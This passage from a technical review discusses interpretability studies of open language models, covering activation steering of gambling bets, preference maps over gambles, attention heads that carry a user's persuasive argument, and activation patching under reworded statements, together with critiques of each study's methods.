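| Built from the model's bets | +4.6 | 4.4 standard deviations | −3.7 |
| Sparse readout | +0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 (could be chance) |
| Tracks the balance | +0.7 | 0.7 | +4.6 |

Only the direction built from bets increased betting when added and reduced it when removed. In Llama, removing it cut the average bet from 21% to 16% of the balance, and adding it at the strongest dose raised bets well beyond the range produced by five random directions. Removing the sparse readout had no detectable effect in either model. Similarly, the directions that Kocielnik and colleagues tested clearly changed behaviour only when they came from the models' own choices.

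Directions fitted to predict behaviour can sometimes change it. When Lee and colleagues fitted a direction to the same target using the raw activations instead of the sparse features, it moved Gemma's bets from 3% of the balance at a dose of −2 to 21% at +3. They had no random directions for comparison in that test, but the result suggests that the sparse features had left out what mattered for the bets.

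The goal instruction raised Gemma's bets fourfold, but copying layer 22 activations from prompts with the goal into prompts without it left bets at 7% to 8% of the balance, indistinguishable from the unpatched level. Layer 22 may still represent the goal despite this result. One possible explanation is that the lower layers keep processing a prompt without the goal as the model writes its reply.

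The direction that changes slot-machine bets doesn't represent a general preference for risk. In Gemma, adding it made the model choose fewer risky options in the investment game, while adding a direction for risky investments lowered slot-machine bets. A bank that steered an AI adviser away from one kind of risk could therefore make it more likely to recommend another. Lee and colleagues had predicted both reversals from the angles between the directions. But only seven of their ten main predictions across three games held, when they had set a standard of eight. All three failures involved a game in which Gemma already took the risk 82% of the time.

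### A map of Gemma's preferences

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, also built a direction from a model's choices, but they used simple gambles with no history of wins and losses. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, so its three probabilities place it in a triangle whose corners are the three certain outcomes.

Gemma 2 9B chose between two such gambles. The researchers kept the chosen one, replaced the other with a gamble drawn at random, and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all. They assumed that the model picks a new gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

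π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π measures how much the model likes a gamble. If it likes one gamble twice as much as another, it picks that one two-thirds of the time. Under this rule, the gambles it keeps pile up in proportion to π, and smoothing them gives a map of its preferences over the triangle. The map didn't resemble the straight, parallel contours of expected utility theory or the fanned-out contours of prospect theory, although the researchers judged this by eye.

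They then asked the model to describe in one word how appealing each gamble was, and recorded its activations. They fitted a regression that sets most weights to zero to predict the map from these activations, and used its weights as the steering direction. For comparison, they built a second direction from the model's answers about what sure amount it would pay for each gamble, and a third from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety".

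The main test used four well-known problems. One offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000, which is close to the client's choice, and another was the same problem with losses. Adding either of the two directions built from the model's own answers moved its choices toward the gamble, and subtracting it moved them toward the sure option. The direction built from words had little effect. The paper plots these shifts and gives statistics for another test, in which the model rated the risk of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping, from 1 to 7.

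| Comparison on the risk ratings | Push towards risk | Push towards caution |
|---|---|---|
| Preference map against words | 7.3 | 0.9 |
| Preference map against sure amounts | 0.2 | 1.3 |

These standardised figures, calculated from the paper's test statistics, are the preference map's average advantage divided by how much that advantage varied between activities. They compare the methods but don't measure how many points a rating moved. The map's advantage over the direction built from sure amounts was small when the researchers pushed the model towards risk. When they pushed it towards caution, the direction built from words beat the one built from sure amounts, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that directions built from behaviour consistently did better.

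The evidence that the direction works is stronger than the evidence that it represents risk preference. The gambles in the triangle differ greatly in expected value, and a model that simply favoured larger payoffs would also produce a map rising towards the $100 corner. The direction may therefore track a gamble's overall attractiveness, including its expected value. Maps restricted to gambles with the same expected value would help isolate the attitude to risk.

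Zhu and colleagues also chose the layer with the largest change on the same four problems they used to report the result, which tends to exaggerate the effect. The chosen layer was layer 39 of 42, close to the output, for choices and layer 8 for ratings. In the paper's sample prompt, the gamble is option A. If the gamble always came first, a push towards the letter "A" would look like a push towards risk, so swapping the options is an essential check.

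### Persuasion through a few heads

Both gambling studies began with behaviour and looked for a direction that changes it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) instead started with a change to the prompt and traced its effect through the model. Four open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, answered factual questions with four options, both with and without the user first arguing for a wrong answer. The argument led the models to switch 30% to 55% of their correct answers to the one the user argued for.

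When the argument had persuaded the model, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from the neutral run into the persuaded run. Most heads made almost no difference, but in Llama 3 8B, restoring one head's output raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 points. Copying only that head's attention weights, without changing the values it gathered, raised it by 42 points. The head mostly copies whichever option it attends to, and the argument changes where it attends. The attention weights are good evidence here because changing them changed the answer.

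To find what redirects the head, Sun and colleagues then replaced the key words in the user's argument, such as the name of the wrong answer, and patched earlier layers between the two versions. A small group of earlier heads picks up those words and changes a signal on the tokens of the answer options. The later head attends to the option with the strongest signal. Setting this signal directly to favor an option made the models choose that option more often. When the researchers held the later heads' attention fixed, patching the earlier layers affected the answer much less, so most of their effect passes through that attention.

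Redundancy is also a problem for patching. Qwen3 4B has two such heads. Restoring them separately raised the probability of the correct answer by 28 and 36 percentage points, but restoring both together raised it by 80.

The same design could test the effect of a client adding "my brother is sure the gamble is the right choice". The neutral and persuasive prompts would differ in this one context feature, and patching would show which activations carry its effect. But all the questions in the study had labelled options, and the mechanism depends on copying one of them. When a client asks what share of her savings to put into stocks, the prompt contains no options to copy, so the model must produce the number some other way.

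### Rewording and the last token

*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (Huang, Padó and Weeber, 2026) examines where the effect of wording arises. Two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models, all open and with 4 to 14 billion parameters, rated their agreement with 239 policy statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers reworded each statement in up to six ways. Four of these rewordings kept the meaning, for example by changing active to passive, and two reversed it by adding "not" or using an antonym.

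A flip means that a model changed sides when the meaning stayed the same, or kept the same side when the meaning was reversed. Depending on the rewording, flips occurred in 3.5% to 27% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and in 0% to 14% for Qwen3 14B. These rates cover only pairs in which the model clearly took a side both times. The larger models took a clear side less often, so their lower rates don't mean that they gave steady opinions on every issue.

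The researchers then patched activations from the original statement into the reworded one. Copying the whole activation at the last token restored the original ratings best, with the effect appearing from the middle layers onwards. Copying only a layer's attention or MLP output restored them much less. Huang and colleagues note that this identifies where a patch is enough to restore the answer, not where the sensitivity to wording begins.

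Their choice to patch the last token makes that limit unavoidable. Rewording changes the number of tokens, so the two prompts line up only at the end, and by the middle layers the last token may already encode the model's answer. The similar results for all kinds of rewording are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. For the two rewordings that reverse the meaning, they also patched only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its answer. Those results describe how the model processes "not" when it gets the answer right, and can't show where in the model the errors arise.

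For the client's gamble, a researcher could learn more by comparing prompts with the same number of tokens. If "80% chance" and "20% chance" differ in one token, patching can trace the number from the position where it appears. Replacing a long phrase such as "an 80% chance of winning" with a sentence that has a different structure loses that advantage.

### From a direction back to the prompt

All the internal experiments here used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The commercial models in the gambling study provided only behavioural data, because outsiders can't read or change their activations. Larger models that reason at length before answering may process the input differently. The gambling results also concern models playing for themselves, not advising a client.

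Steering can also damage the replies. In the gambling study, strong steering produced more replies that couldn't be read as a bet. For the slot machine, Lee and colleagues accepted a steering strength if at least 80% of Gemma's replies or 50% of Llama's were readable. If the unreadable replies would mostly have been cautious, the average of the remaining bets would rise even if steering didn't change them. A useful check is to count unreadable replies as bets of zero, which hardly changed the result in one Gemma comparison.

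A more basic problem is that changing a model's advice by adding a direction to its activations doesn't show which feature of the prompt normally changes that advice. Suppose adding a direction makes a model recommend the gamble to the 62-year-old client. Her remark about risk, the favourable odds and the size of the prize might each push activations along that direction, or none of them might. Steering would have the same result in every case.

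To connect the two, a researcher has to edit the prompt and intervene on the activations in the same experiment. Suppose the log-odds of "gamble" are 2.0 when the client is "comfortable with risk" and −1.0 when she is "nervous about risk". The researcher runs the "comfortable" prompt again, but keeps the activation's extent along the direction at its value from the "nervous" prompt:

h + (u · h_nervous − u · h) × u

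If the log-odds fall to −0.4, the direction carries 80% of the remark's effect on the advice (2.4 of 3.0 units). If they stay near 2.0, the remark affects the advice by another route, even though steering along the direction also changes it. Repeating the test with the odds and the client's age would show whether the direction carries the effect of one feature or several. The test would again need random directions as a control.

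Lee and colleagues found that the same dose of the direction built from bets moved Gemma's bets further when the prompt included the self-set goal, with a slope of 4.7 percentage points per unit of dose instead of 3.6. An instruction to maximise rewards lowered the slope to 2.2, although it was also meant to encourage risk-taking. So the prompt changes how strongly the direction acts, but this doesn't show that the goal instruction raises bets by moving activations along that direction. Removing the direction while the goal is in the prompt would test this, by showing how much of the rise in bets from 5% to 22% of the balance remains.
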